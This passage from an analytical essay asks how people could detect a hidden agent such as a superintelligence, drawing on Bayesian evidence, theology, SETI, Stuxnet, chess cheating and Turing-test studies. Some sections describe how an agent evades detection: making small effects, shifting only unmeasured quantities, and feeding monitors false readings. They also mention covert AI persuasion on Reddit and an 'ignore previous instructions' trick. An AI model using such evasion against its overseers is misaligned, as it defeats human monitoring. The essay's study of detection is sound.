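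Montañez uses the theorem to argue for taking intelligent design seriously as a method. He argues that if the Turing test can detect intelligence from typed words, other tests might detect it in nature, and he cites the insect gears to show how closely living things resemble human inventions. Most biologists would draw the opposite conclusion from the gears, since evolution explains them without a designer. Montañez is more persuasive about unknown agents. He concedes that such tests might miss a mind very unlike ours. He prefers misses to false alarms, but anyone worried about a hidden superintelligence has good reason not to share that preference.

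### Five mishaps

The five failed attacks in Lem's story show how such evidence accumulates. Suppose each mishap had a probability of 0.1 if nobody interfered and 0.9 if an agent did, and the mishaps were independent. Each one is nine times as probable with an agent, so the likelihood ratio for all five is 9⁵, or about 59,000. An observer would multiply their prior odds that an agent was interfering by this ratio to get the new odds.

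| Probability of an agent before | Probability after five mishaps |
|---|---|
| One in a million | About 6 per cent |
| One in 1,000 | About 98 per cent |

The same evidence nearly convinces one observer and leaves the other doubtful, and neither has made a mistake in reasoning.

The ratio of 59,000 is much less certain than the arithmetic used to calculate it. Amateur bomb plots probably fail more than one time in ten. If half of them fail without interference, the ratio drops to about 19, and the observer who started with a probability of one in 1,000 ends with about 2 per cent. The mishaps may not be independent either. If there is one chance in 100 that the plotters were so careless that all five attempts would have failed anyway, the ratio is at most about 59, however unlikely five separate accidents would have been.

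### An agent that does less

An agent that causes nine mishaps in every ten attempts is easy to catch. One that raises the rate from 0.10 to 0.15 is much harder. When such an agent is at work, each observation gives on average

0.15 ln(0.15/0.10) + 0.85 ln(0.85/0.90) ≈ 0.012 nats

of evidence for it. A likelihood ratio of a million is about 13.8 nats, so reaching it takes about 1,130 observations. Even that would bring someone who started at one in a million only to even odds.

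| Mishap rate with the agent | Nats per observation | Observations for a ratio of a million | Extra mishaps by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.76 | 8 | 6 |
| 0.15 | 0.012 | 1,130 | 56 |
| 0.11 | 0.0005 | 25,600 | 256 |

An agent can therefore reduce its risk of detection by having a smaller effect each time it acts. For small effects, the evidence from each observation is roughly proportional to the square of the effect's size. An agent that halves its effect can act about four times as often before the evidence reaches the same level, and so achieves about twice as much in total. This strategy works if the agent has thousands of opportunities and no deadline, but not if it needs one large result this month.

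These figures are optimistic because they assume the observer knows exactly what rate to expect with and without the agent. Suppose the observer believes that the natural rate is 0.10 when it is really 0.13. Even with nobody interfering, each observation adds, on average, about 0.003 nats of evidence for an agent that raises the rate to 0.15. After about 4,600 observations, the likelihood ratio in favour of this nonexistent agent reaches a million, and more data only increases it. Observers could also miss a real agent. If it was already at work when they measured the natural rate, they would take 0.15 to be normal, and counting mishaps would never reveal the agent.

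The observer also has to count the right thing. Suppose an agent prevents as many breakdowns as it causes but chooses which lorries break down. The overall rate stays at 0.10, so someone who only counts breakdowns won't detect the agent even after a million of them. Someone who also records what each lorry was carrying might notice after a few dozen that those with explosives never arrive. For a hidden agent, this is a better strategy than causing fewer mishaps, because it can greatly affect what it cares about without changing what people measure. But the agent has to know what people measure, and they can change that without telling it.

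### Could a program detect a superintelligence?

Examining a system's code may not be enough to tell whether it is superintelligent. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) argue that no program can judge this correctly for every program whose code it reads, and that "we may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived".

The argument starts from the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly decide, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop or run for ever. If a program could detect superintelligence perfectly, it could be used to solve this problem. For any program T, someone could write a new program that runs T and then, if T stops, starts a known superintelligence. The new program would act superintelligently only if T stops, so the detector's answer would reveal whether T stops,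 which Turing proved no program can decide in every case. Rice's theorem extends the result to any property of what programs compute, provided that some programs have the property and others don't.

The proof is valid, but it only rules out a procedure that is right about all programs, including ones built to defeat it. It doesn't rule out a detector that is right about most programs and answers "don't know" for the rest. For example, we can tell without a general procedure that a program that prints the date and stops is not superintelligent. Rice's theorem also covers only what a program computes, not how fast. A program that finds a perfect chess move after a trillion years computes the same thing as one that finds it in a second, but only the fast one could use the move in a timed game. If superintelligence means doing well within a time limit, the theorem doesn't directly apply.

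Alfonseca and colleagues point out that engineers already prove that some programs behave correctly, for example in train scheduling, but only for highly restricted classes. They doubt this could work for a superintelligence, which would take in the state of the world and could run any program. This is a serious practical difficulty, but a system's ability to run any program doesn't make it impossible to establish facts about the one it is running.

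People have since solved part of Alfonseca and colleagues' own example of an undecidable problem by working case by case. A busy beaver is a very simple computer that leaves more marks on its tape before stopping than any other with the same number of internal states. No general method can identify busy beavers. When the paper was written, the best five-state machine anyone had found stopped after 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 others were unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration settled every remaining case, using different methods for different kinds of machine, and confirmed the record with a computer-checked proof. A superintelligence would be vastly larger than a five-state machine, so the same approach might fail, but the theorem gives no reason to think it must.

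## What follows from seeing no agent

Suppose engineers examine every power cut in a city for a year and find only worn cables and overloaded circuits. They may conclude that no saboteur is at work. Someone who believes in a brilliant saboteur can reply that such a person would leave nothing to find. Philosophers of religion have argued over the same reply about God since the 1980s. Their debate helps show when failing to see something is a reason to think it isn't there.

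### Dogs, fleas and a fawn

Philosophers call the step from "we see no such thing" to "there is probably no such thing" a noseeum inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skeptical Theism* traces the name to the no-see-um, an insect that is usually too small to see but can leave a nasty welt. Some of these inferences are good. Rowe (2006), in *Friendly Atheism, Skeptical Theism, and the Problem of Evil*, recounts an example from the philosopher Stephen Wykstra. Someone who looks into a garage and sees no dog can conclude that there is no dog, but someone who sees no fleas can't conclude that there are no fleas.

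In 1984 Wykstra proposed a condition that explains the difference. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Evidential Problem of Evil* gives a simplified version, in which people may infer that there is no x from seeing none only if it is reasonable for them to believe that they would probably have noticed one. Whether they meet the condition depends on how they checked. A doctor who drops a needle, glances at it and declares it free of germs fails the condition, because a contaminated needle would look the same, but a doctor who examines it under a microscope might meet it.

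Wykstra was replying to William Rowe's 1979 argument. Rowe imagined a fawn that is badly burned in a forest fire started by lightning and suffers for days before it dies. Nobody can think of any good that an all-powerful being could have achieved only by letting this happen. Rowe inferred that there is probably no such good, and so the suffering is probably pointless. He concluded that God probably doesn't exist, since a perfectly good and all-powerful God would prevent pointless suffering.

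Wykstra answered that God's reasons would be more like fleas than like dogs. He compared people to a one-month-old baby, who cannot work out why its parents allow some of its pains. Rowe could exploit the differences between adults and babies, so William Alston, a philosopher who agreed with Wykstra, chose other comparisons. In one of them, a chess beginner who sees no reason for a move by Garry Kasparov would be foolish to conclude that Kasparov had none. This position is called "sceptical theism", but an atheist could accept it, because it is only a claim about what people can see.

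Rowe thought the comparison with parents worked against Wykstra. Loving parents may be unable to explain to a small child why it has to be in hospital, but they do everything they can to comfort it. Many people have suffered terribly without any sense that God was comforting them. Rowe also pointed out that Kasparov has a good reason to hide his plans from an opponent, whereas a loving God would want people to understand, because that would help them bear what happens.

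Rowe also replied that if God exists, God knows of goods that people cannot conceive, but it doesn't follow that God permits suffering for the sake of those goods. Wykstra had to assume that God does, and Rowe objected that by adding this assumption he had stopped defending the simple claim that God exists and was defending a more detailed one.

### From God to a superintelligence

Wykstra's condition and his point about the gap in knowledge apply to saboteurs and superintelligences as well as to God. Any agent that knows far more than people do may have reasons that people would never think of, whether kind, cruel or neither. So people who see no point in an event can't conclude that no agent had a reason for it.

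Rowe's reply about the hospital doesn't apply to a superintelligence, because it depends on God's goodness. An indifferent superintelligence would have no reason to comfort people or explain itself, and one competing with them would have Kasparov's reason to keep quiet. Its silence would be less surprising than a loving God's, and so would be weaker evidence that it did not exist. If its makers had tried to train it to be open with people, its silence would be stronger evidence, to the extent that the training was likely to have worked.

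His other reply applies fully here. A superintelligence would know strategies that people could not foresee, but it might not need them. A burglar who can pick any lock will still climb through an open window. A superintelligence's intelligence alone doesn't show that people would see no trace of it. One would also have to show that it would use methods that leave none.

The baby and the chess beginner also fail to understand a purpose, but the baby knows that its parents are there, and the beginner knows that Kasparov has moved. These comparisons support the view that people would be unable to explain a superintelligence's actions, not the view that people would fail to recognise them as actions. The fleas are a better comparison for the second view.

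### How much silence changes a probability

Let p be the probability that an agent is at work, as judged before anyone looks for it, and let s be the chance that the search would find a trace if the agent were there. If the search never raises a false alarm, the probability after it finds nothing is

p(1 − s) / (1 − ps).

Someone who starts at 1 per cent should then revise as follows:

| Chance that the search would have found a trace | Probability of an agent after finding none |
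|---|---|
| 0 | 1 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 0.9 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 0.5 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 0.1 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 0.01 per cent |

If a hidden agent would leave no trace, the world would look the same with or without it, so finding no trace doesn't change the probability that it exists. Believers in such an agent are right that the search hasn't refuted them, but finding nothing isn't evidence for the agent either, so they still need some other reason to believe in it.

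The table also shows that Wykstra's condition sets a high standard. In a later version, he and Timothy Perrine put the threshold at one half, so a search with a 10 per cent chance of success would not entitle anyone to conclude that no agent exists, though its failure would make an agent slightly less probable. Paul Draper analysed the condition in *Confirmation theory and the core of CORNEA* and concluded that if we wouldn't expect to know God's reasons, our failure to find them is not strong evidence against God. It could still be weak evidence, and Wykstra himself later backed away from saying that it was no evidence at all, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

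Weak evidence can add up. If 44 searches each had an independent 10 per cent chance of finding a trace, finding nothing would be about as informative as finding nothing in a single search with a 99 per cent chance. But repeated searches are rarely independent, because they tend to miss the same things. Perrine and Wykstra give the example of someone who thinks that the Earth orbits the Sun while always keeping the same side towards it. One sunrise refutes this, but further sunrises do nothing to refute the view that the Earth orbits the Sun and also spins.

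Suppose that the initial 1 per cent is split equally between an agent that each search has an even chance of finding and an agent that never leaves a trace. Ten failed searches nearly eliminate the detectable agent, so the total falls to about 0.5 per cent and stays there however many more searches fail. Someone who responds to each failure by saying that the agent must be better hidden is defending a possibility that was always half as likely as the one they began with. The narrator of Lem's story makes this kind of claim in saying that Golem, unlike Honest Annie, would have left no pattern for the plotters to notice.

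### The cost of a hypothesis that fits everything

Suspecting a hidden agent that could want anything and do anything doesn't help people decide what to do, because such an agent is compatible with every observation. A repair crew with this suspicion may wonder whether to replace a blown fuse. The agent may want the lights off, or it may have blown the fuse so that the crew would replace it. Unless the crew has some idea of what the agent wants, the suspicion gives them no reason to prefer either choice, and they may as well do what they would have done anyway.

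Sceptical theists face a similar problem. If every apparently pointless evil has a purpose that people can't see, it is unclear why anyone should prevent it. Some reply that God has commanded people to help. Others say that God's purpose may be to give people the chance to prevent the evil, in which case they should take it. People who believe in a hidden agent with unknown goals can't use either reply.

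A more specific hypothesis can guide decisions, although it can also be wrong. For example, someone who thinks a hidden AI system would need a lot of electricity has a reason to check the meters at data centres. People deciding whether to build a superintelligence also have a reason to consider that it could act unseen, because they can make that decision before there is anything to detect.

Sceptical theism could also lead people to doubt far more than they intended. If God might have reasons to deceive people that nobody can conceive, then God might have made a young Earth look old. The philosopher Ian Wilks, whose argument Jonback discusses, says that sceptical theists must even allow that the Sun may orbit the Earth, since God could have an unknown reason to make the astronomical evidence suggest otherwise. Michael Bergmann, who defends sceptical theism, answers that people can know ordinary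 facts without first proving that nobody is deceiving them.

A superintelligence that people built would be a more limited threat to knowledge. It could not have tampered with anything before it existed, and it could alter only the records it could reach. People who distrusted a database could compare it with an atlas printed in 1990. If the supposed agent were ancient and could alter anything, people would have to doubt much more, including what they know about computers and minds. That knowledge was their reason for thinking that such an agent was possible.

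### Aliens that look like nature

Alston also compared Rowe's inference to concluding that there is no life elsewhere in the universe because nobody has found any. The search for extraterrestrial technology is a useful case because astronomers can often calculate what they should see if a particular kind of agent were there.

Our galaxy is billions of years old and contains more than a hundred billion stars. If technological civilisations were common, some should have had time to produce effects visible from Earth, but astronomers have found none. This puzzle is called the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi. The Technium's *Undetectable Technology* quotes a response from the science-fiction writer Karl Schroeder, who adapted Arthur C. Clarke's remark that any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic. In Schroeder's version it is "indistinguishable from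 Nature", so either advanced aliens don't exist or we can't see them. Astronomers look for waste, such as stray signals, light and heat, and he expects successful civilisations to be efficient enough to produce hardly any.

In Nautilus' *Is Physical Law an Alien Intelligence?*, the astronomer Caleb Scharf asks whether life could become so advanced that it would look like physics itself. He points out that the gap is much smaller when advanced technology looks like magic, as Arthur C. Clarke described. Prehistoric farmers would be astonished by a visitor with an iPhone, but they would still recognise the visitor as someone like them.

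Lem had a different idea, at the very end of Golem's last lecture. Golem says that if the equations of general relativity contain a "psychozoic constant" (Lem's invention), our neighbours in space have been engineering the collapse of stars for millions of years rather than trying to signal to us, and we mistake the side effects for "fiery freaks of Nature".

Schroeder expects advanced aliens to leave almost no waste, while Golem expects them to leave spectacular amounts. Anyone who switches between these ideas can explain whatever astronomers see. The ideas are more useful separately, because evidence can then count against each one. Golem's idea would gain support if some kind of stellar explosion kept departing from physical predictions, and it loses support as astronomers explain such explosions in detail without invoking engineers. Finding a wasteful civilisation would be strong evidence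 against Schroeder's idea.

### Signals that look like noise

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed in the 1940s why an efficiently coded message looks random. In English, the letter u nearly always follows q, so the u adds almost no information and a good code can leave it out. A perfect code removes every such regularity, so someone who doesn't know the code can't tell the message from noise.

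Lachmann, Newman and Moore, in *The Physical Limits of Communication*, proved a similar result for light and radio waves. They imagined a box with perfectly reflecting walls. A sender puts the radiation inside the box into one of many possible states, each of which stands for a different message. If the sender uses state i with probability pᵢ, the average information in a message is

−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

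The sender can use any number of photons but has a fixed average amount of energy to spend. The probabilities that carry the most information are then proportional to

e^(−Eᵢ/kT),

where Eᵢ is the energy of the state, k is Boltzmann's constant, and T depends on how much energy the sender has. These are also the probabilities for radiation inside an oven at temperature T. The proof extends to transmitted signals, so a receiver who didn't know the code would see only thermal radiation, the glow that a warm object gives off because of its temperature.

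This is the best argument that a signal could be in plain view and still pass for nature. The sender would only need to want to save energy, not to hide. But *Interstellar communication. III. Optimal frequency to maximize data rate* (2017) points out that the result assumes nothing between the sender and the receiver absorbs the signal. Gas and dust in space block some frequencies more than others. An efficient sender would avoid those frequencies, which would leave sharp edges in the spectrum where a natural source would fade gradually. At wavelengths near a nanometre, the signal would also appear to come from something at about 3 million degrees, hotter than the surface of any star. Astronomers would want to explain such a signal, even if they didn't realise it was a message.

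A sender who wanted attention would concentrate the signal's energy into a very short flash or a very narrow range of frequencies. *Strategies and Advice for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2021) explains why natural sources can't easily produce such signals. Atoms in a gas move at different speeds, which spreads out the frequencies of the light they emit, so a signal with a much narrower range must be technological. The failure to find such signals is therefore better evidence against aliens trying to contact us than against aliens talking to one another.

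### Waste heat

A civilisation can hide its messages by coding them, but it can't hide its energy use in the same way. Machines turn nearly all the energy they use into heat, which they have to shed to avoid getting hotter and hotter. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson pointed out that a civilisation that surrounded its star with energy collectors, a structure astronomers call a Dyson sphere, would glow in the infrared.

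Its temperature is easy to estimate. If a shell of radius R absorbs all the light from a star of power L and radiates it away from its outer surface, its temperature T settles at the value for which

L = 4πR²σT⁴,

where σ is a known constant. A shell round the Sun at the Earth's distance would be at about 394 kelvin, or 120 °C, and would glow most brightly at a wavelength of about 7 micrometres. Its builders could make it less conspicuous by making it larger and colder. At a hundred times the Earth's distance it would be at only 39 kelvin and would glow mainly at about 74 micrometres, but it would need 10,000 times the surface area.

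NASA's Wide-field Infrared Survey Explorer (WISE) mapped the whole sky at four wavelengths between about 3 and 22 micrometres, which let astronomers look for this heat in other galaxies. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. II* (2014) concluded from the WISE catalogue that civilisations using the energy of an entire galaxy are very rare in the local universe. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III* (2015) reported a fuller survey of about 100,000 galaxies and found none in which a civilisation could have been turning more than 85 per cent of the starlight into mid-infrared heat. Only 50 galaxies were bright enough in the mid-infrared for the figure to exceed 50 per cent, and dust warmed by young stars can produce the same glow.

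The survey easily meets Wykstra's condition for a civilisation that uses most of its galaxy's starlight and sheds the heat at ordinary temperatures, because astronomers would almost certainly have seen the glow. It provides very little evidence about a civilisation that uses 1 per cent of the starlight, because differences in dust between galaxies would hide so little extra heat.

Schroeder could reply that efficient civilisations need less energy, but they could also use the energy they save to do more, as people often do. His thesis explains the survey's result only if it holds for every advanced civilisation in 100,000 galaxies, because a single expansive exception would have been visible. It more plausibly explains why some civilisations are hard to see than why the survey found none.

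An agent's heat shows how much energy it uses, not how intelligent it is. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. A superintelligence that covered a desert with machinery would be easy to detect from its heat, but one that sent persuasive emails from an ordinary data centre would not.

### Pulsars

In 1967 Jocelyn Bell, a graduate student at Cambridge, found a radio source that pulsed very regularly, once every 1.34 seconds. The pulses were so short that the source had to be smaller than the Earth, because signals from different parts of a larger source would have arrived at different times and blurred them. Nobody had seen anything in nature behave like this. Bell and her supervisor, Antony Hewish, labelled the source LGM-1, for "little green men", partly as a joke.

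They also tested the idea. A transmitter on a planet would move towards and away from the Earth as the planet orbited its star, so the pulses would arrive slightly closer together and then slightly further apart. The observations showed only the effect of the Earth's own motion. Within weeks Bell found a second pulsing source in a different part of the sky, and two civilisations seemed very unlikely to be sending such similar signals to the Earth at the same time. Astronomers soon concluded that the sources, which they named pulsars, were spinning neutron stars, the tiny, extremely dense remains of exploded stars. Each sends out a beam that sweeps past the Earth like the light from a lighthouse.

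Theorists had predicted neutron stars in the 1930s, but nobody had expected them to emit regular pulses. The pulses looked like evidence of an agent because astronomers knew of no natural source for them. The false alarm did little harm, since Bell and Hewish kept looking for other explanations and never announced that they had found aliens. But it shows that an event can seem impossible without an agent simply because people don't yet know of a natural cause.

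### Seven stars

More recently, *Project Hephaistos* (Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2024) combined WISE data with two other surveys to search for Dyson spheres among about 5 million stars within about 1,000 light years. It identified seven candidates, all M dwarfs (small, cool, red stars), that gave off more infrared than such stars should. The excess matched the expected glow of partial shells at 100 to 300 kelvin. Warm dust often surrounds young stars, but these showed no obvious signs of youth.

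The weak point was the blurriness of the WISE images, which at 12 micrometres have trouble separating objects less than about 6 arcseconds apart (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Infrared light from a dusty galaxy far behind a star could therefore seem to come from the star. Soon after the candidates appeared, *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates* (2024) reported radio sources close to three of them. Galaxies with active black holes often emit steady radio waves that telescopes can detect, but M dwarfs seldom do.

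Ren, Garrett and colleagues then checked whether the infrared light came from exactly the same place as each star and looked for faint neighbours in older images (*Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, 2026). In the same month, Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues reported observing two candidates with the James Webb Space Telescope, which takes much sharper images (*Project Hephaistos*, 2026).

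| Candidate | What later observations showed |
|---|---|
| A | A radio source nearby, probably a background galaxy |
| B | Contamination from a background radio source |
| C | Contamination from a neighbour 3.5 arcseconds away |
| D | A dusty galaxy about 1 arcsecond away, probably with an active black hole |
| E | A dusty galaxy about 1 arcsecond away, forming many stars |
| F | No obvious contamination |
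| G | A galaxy with an active black hole, more than 5 arcseconds away |

A Dyson sphere round candidate D or E would be less than a hundredth of an arcsecond across, so it and the star would appear as a single point even in Webb's images. The images instead showed a separate object beside each star, and spectra showed that both objects are far outside our galaxy. At 15 micrometres, the star contributed only about 2 per cent of the light from candidate D.

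Suazo and colleagues had thought that background galaxies could explain only a minority of the candidates. They estimated that about 12 stars in a million would have a suitable galaxy close behind them, and applied this rate to the 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at its longer wavelengths, which gives two or three cases. But Zackrisson and colleagues point out that some of those stars may have been detected at these wavelengths only because a galaxy behind them made them look brighter. Applying the same rate to all 5 million stars gives about 60 cases. They think 60 is too high, because other checks would have removed many of those stars, but the original calculation had still underestimated how common chance alignments were.

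Candidate F remains unexplained, but this is weaker evidence for a Dyson sphere than it sounds. Ren and colleagues found no obvious contamination in D or E either, and warned that their method could not detect a galaxy almost exactly behind a star. Webb images later showed galaxies beside both D and E. An astronomer who concluded from the older images that nothing was behind F would be making the same mistake as the doctor who saw no germs on the needle and assumed there were none.

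## How well people detect agents, including today's AI

People will describe something as an agent on very little evidence. In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short silent film in which two triangles and a disc move in and around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. They asked the students to write down what happened. Only one student described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms. The others described living things, usually people, who fought and chased one another.

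The students knew that triangles have no wishes, and the question they answered had no right answer, so the film shows how readily people talk about goals but not how accurately they detect goals. Gao, Newman and Scholl (2009) studied accuracy in *The psychophysics of chasing*, using displays of moving shapes in which one shape, the "wolf", might be pursuing another, the "sheep". They varied the "chasing subtlety", the largest angle by which the wolf's heading may stray from the direction of the sheep. At zero degrees, the wolf always heads straight for the sheep. At 30 degrees, it may head up to 30 degrees to either side.

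Observers got worse at detecting the chase as this angle grew. The wolf, however, loses little by straying. If every heading within an angle θ on either side is equally likely, its average speed towards a distant, stationary sheep is its full speed multiplied by

sin θ / θ,

with θ in radians. This is 95 per cent at 30 degrees, 83 per cent at 60 and 64 per cent at 90.

In another task, participants steered the sheep and had to escape a wolf they could identify only by its movements. According to Yale Scientific magazine, a wolf that headed straight for the sheep was easy to spot and avoid, while one that approached very indirectly was hard to spot but seldom caught anything. Wolves between these extremes were the most dangerous, as one would expect if acting more effectively also makes an agent easier to detect.

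Irrelevant cues can also mislead people. An abstract reproduced in Bownds's *Wolfpack effect* (2010) describes displays in which arrow-like darts moved at random but kept pointing at a disc. The darts looked like a pack hunting the disc, which made observers worse at detecting a real chase. Chases can be hard to find even without such cues. In *Linking perceptual animacy to attention*, each extra object in the display slowed the search for a chase twice as much as it slowed the search for objects of the same colour. So people who see agents in a simple animation may still miss one among many other objects.

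### Do people see too many agents?

Some psychologists think evolution made people prone to false alarms. Suppose running from a rustle in the grass takes one unit of effort, and staying put when there is a predator does harm equivalent to 99 units. Running is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a predator exceeds about 1 per cent, so a sensible animal may run from the wind dozens of times for each predator it escapes. On this theory, people inherited a "hypersensitive agency detection device" that similarly errs towards detecting agents that aren't there, which may help explain belief in ghosts and gods.

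The calculation supports running, but an animal can run without perceiving a predator or believing that one is there. Maij, van Schie and van Elk (2019), in *The boundary conditions of the hypersensitive agency detection device*, tested the perceptual claim by making participants feel threatened and then asking them to detect agents in ambiguous material. If the theory were right, threatened participants should have detected more agents that weren't there, but the experiments gave it only weak support.

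A rival theory holds that people perceive agents where they expect to find them. *Revisiting Feeling of Threat and Agency Detection* points out that the two theories make different predictions about the effect of threat. In *Agency detection in predictive minds*, Andersen and colleagues (2019) directly tested the effect of expectations by asking people to report any beings they met in a virtual forest. Participants who thought they were likely to meet one made far more false detections than those who thought it unlikely. Poor visibility also increased false detections, but much less.

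People who report supernatural experiences don't seem to be especially good at spotting agents either. In *Chasing the supernatural*, they were worse than others at detecting the wolf and escaping it. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that seeing agents where others see none does not keep people from missing agents that are there.

If expectations matter this much, a general human bias towards seeing agents would be a poor safeguard against a superintelligence that nobody had heard of.

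### The centrifuges at Natanz

Stuxnet, a computer program that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, is a well-documented case of people failing to detect an agent. The plant used thousands of centrifuges, whose rotors spin extremely fast to separate one kind of uranium from another. According to Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011), the program took over the devices that control the rotors' speed. It raised the frequency of the motors' power supply from 1,064 to 1,410 hertz for 15 minutes, waited about 27 days, and then lowered it to 2 hertz for 50 minutes. Meanwhile it fed the monitoring system recordings of normal operation.

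When centrifuges broke at Natanz, engineers blamed bad parts or one another. David Sanger reported in *The New York Times* in 2012 that American officials had wanted this confusion. The United States and Israel had reportedly built the computer program that damaged the centrifuges, although neither government has formally acknowledged it.

The engineers had all the concepts they needed, since they knew about computers and sabotage and knew which countries wanted to stop them. But their centrifuges were unreliable even without sabotage. In *Countdown to Zero Day* (2014), the journalist Kim Zetter writes that the plant normally replaced up to 10 per cent of its centrifuges a year, or about 800 of the 8,700 then installed. Later estimates suggest it replaced between 1,000 and 2,000 over a few months around the end of 2009.

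Normal losses over a few months would have been perhaps 200 or 300 centrifuges, so chance alone could not explain the excess. A faulty batch of parts could, because centrifuges built with them would tend to fail together. Engineers who knew only the number of failures had good reason to suspect the parts. To notice the sabotage, they would have had to measure the rotors' speed with an instrument that the program did not control.

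Stuxnet was discovered outside the plant it attacked. In June 2010 a small antivirus company in Belarus investigated a computer in Iran that kept restarting and found an unfamiliar malicious program on it. Other analysts then spent months working out what the program was for. The attackers had imitated mechanical failure well enough to fool the plant's staff, but they had not controlled how their program behaved on every computer it reached.

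Stuxnet shows that people can fail to notice sabotage even without a large gap in intelligence between the two sides. Both sides were people with much the same scientific knowledge, and the saboteurs knew what their targets expected to see. We can't use the case to estimate how often such sabotage succeeds, because undiscovered successes are missing from the record.

### A move that nobody chose

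Kasparov made the opposite mistake in his 1997 match against Deep Blue. Near the end of the first game, which Kasparov won, the program moved a rook for no obvious reason. Kasparov and his team found that the natural alternative would also have lost, but only after a very long sequence of moves. They concluded that Deep Blue had seen that far ahead.

Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's programmers, later gave Nate Silver a different explanation, which Silver reported in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012). A bug had left the program unable to choose, so it had played a legal move at random. Kasparov was right that he faced an agent, because Deep Blue was trying to win the game, but his false alarm was to treat a malfunction as an action. For one move he was playing RandomBlue, the imaginary opponent that picks moves at random, and he read the move as skill because he knew how strong Deep Blue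 was.

In the second game, Deep Blue passed up a chance to attack with its queen and made quiet moves that struck Kasparov as human. He resigned in a position that analysts soon judged a draw, and later suggested that a strong player had secretly helped the machine. IBM denied this and eventually published the program's logs. Silver thinks the rook move had led Kasparov to overestimate his opponent, though nobody can know how much that contributed to his resignation.

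Anyone who knows that a superintelligence exists could make the same mistake with its faults. The more capable people think a system is, the more easily they can imagine a deep plan behind an error, and the harder it is for any error to change their minds.

### Catching hidden engines

Chess has since produced one of the clearest successes in detecting a hidden agent. A phone can now run an engine that plays better than any human, so a player can cheat by secretly consulting one. A single brilliant move is weak evidence of cheating, because strong players find brilliant moves too. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, therefore compares many of a player's moves with those expected of an honest player with the same rating.

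The reasoning works roughly as follows. Suppose that honest players with a certain rating choose the engine's favourite move in 55 per cent of positions, and that a suspect does so in 70 per cent of 250 positions. If the positions are independent, the standard deviation of an honest player's result is

√(0.55 × 0.45 / 250) ≈ 0.031,

or about 3 percentage points. The suspect is 15 points above expectation, which is 4.8 standard deviations. An honest player would do this about once in a million such tests. Regan's actual model is more elaborate, because some positions have only one sensible move while others have several, and it also considers how costly the player's mistakes were.

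The officials need a high threshold because they test so many players. If they checked 100,000 honest performances a year and flagged everyone who was at least three standard deviations above expectation, they would accuse about 135 innocent people. With a threshold of 4.8 standard deviations, they would accuse about one every ten years.

By 2019 the grandmaster Igors Rausis had raised his rating to nearly 2700 at the age of 58, when most players are in decline. Officials of the international chess federation, FIDE, had been watching him for months because of Regan's statistical analysis. Separate evidence then came from a photograph of him with a phone in a toilet during a tournament in Strasbourg, and he admitted cheating.

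The method succeeds because the background model is unusually good. Officials have millions of recorded games and every player's rating, and they can run the engine that the cheat might have used. They don't need to understand why the engine's moves are good. But a careful cheat can still escape detection, because one engine move at the right moment can decide a game. Someone who consults an engine once in each of nine games changes at most nine of the 250 moves, which raises their agreement with the engine by at most 3.6 percentage points, or about 1.1 standard deviations. Roughly one honest player in eight would exceed their expected agreement by that much through luck.

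### Mistaking machines for people

More recently, people have failed to notice AI systems acting on their own or on someone's behalf. These cases can show which weaknesses in human observers can already be exploited by systems much less capable than a superintelligence, though not how well a superintelligence would hide or whether it would want to.

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) measured how well people can tell a chatbot from a person. The study recruited 126 students and 158 online workers, and analysed 1,023 games. In each game, an interrogator exchanged text messages with a human and an AI system at the same time for up to five minutes, then said which was the human. Some language models received only brief instructions to pass as human, while others were also told to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. For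 comparison, the study included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s.

| AI system | How often interrogators chose it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 73 per cent |
| LLaMa-3.1 with a persona | 56 per cent |
| LLaMa-3.1 without a persona | 38 per cent |
| GPT-4.5 without a persona | 36 per cent |
| ELIZA | 23 per cent |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 21 per cent |

Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time. If they had been unable to tell it from a person, they would have picked it about half the time. Reversing their answers would have made them right in 73 per cent of those games, so the conversations did contain evidence about which witness was the machine, but people misread it.

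Interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games. They were most accurate when they said something strange or tried a known trick for disrupting language models, such as telling the witness to ignore its previous instructions, but few did so. People who knew more about language models or used chatbots more often were not consistently more accurate. The persona doubled GPT-4.5's success rate without making the model more intelligent, which suggests that imitating what interrogators expected mattered more than general ability.

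The interrogators also had two advantages that people rarely have outside a laboratory: they knew that exactly one of the two witnesses was a machine, and they could question both. But they had only five minutes and little at stake. Their task was still easier than detecting whether anyone was acting at all, because every message plainly came from a person or a machine.

Members of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people ask others to argue against their opinions, had no such warning. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly used AI systems to take part in its debates. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' summary, says that for each post a language model drafted 16 replies and another chose the best. The accounts waited between ten minutes and three hours before posting the chosen reply. Some replies drew on guesses about the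 original poster's age, sex and politics. A researcher checked every comment for harmful content.

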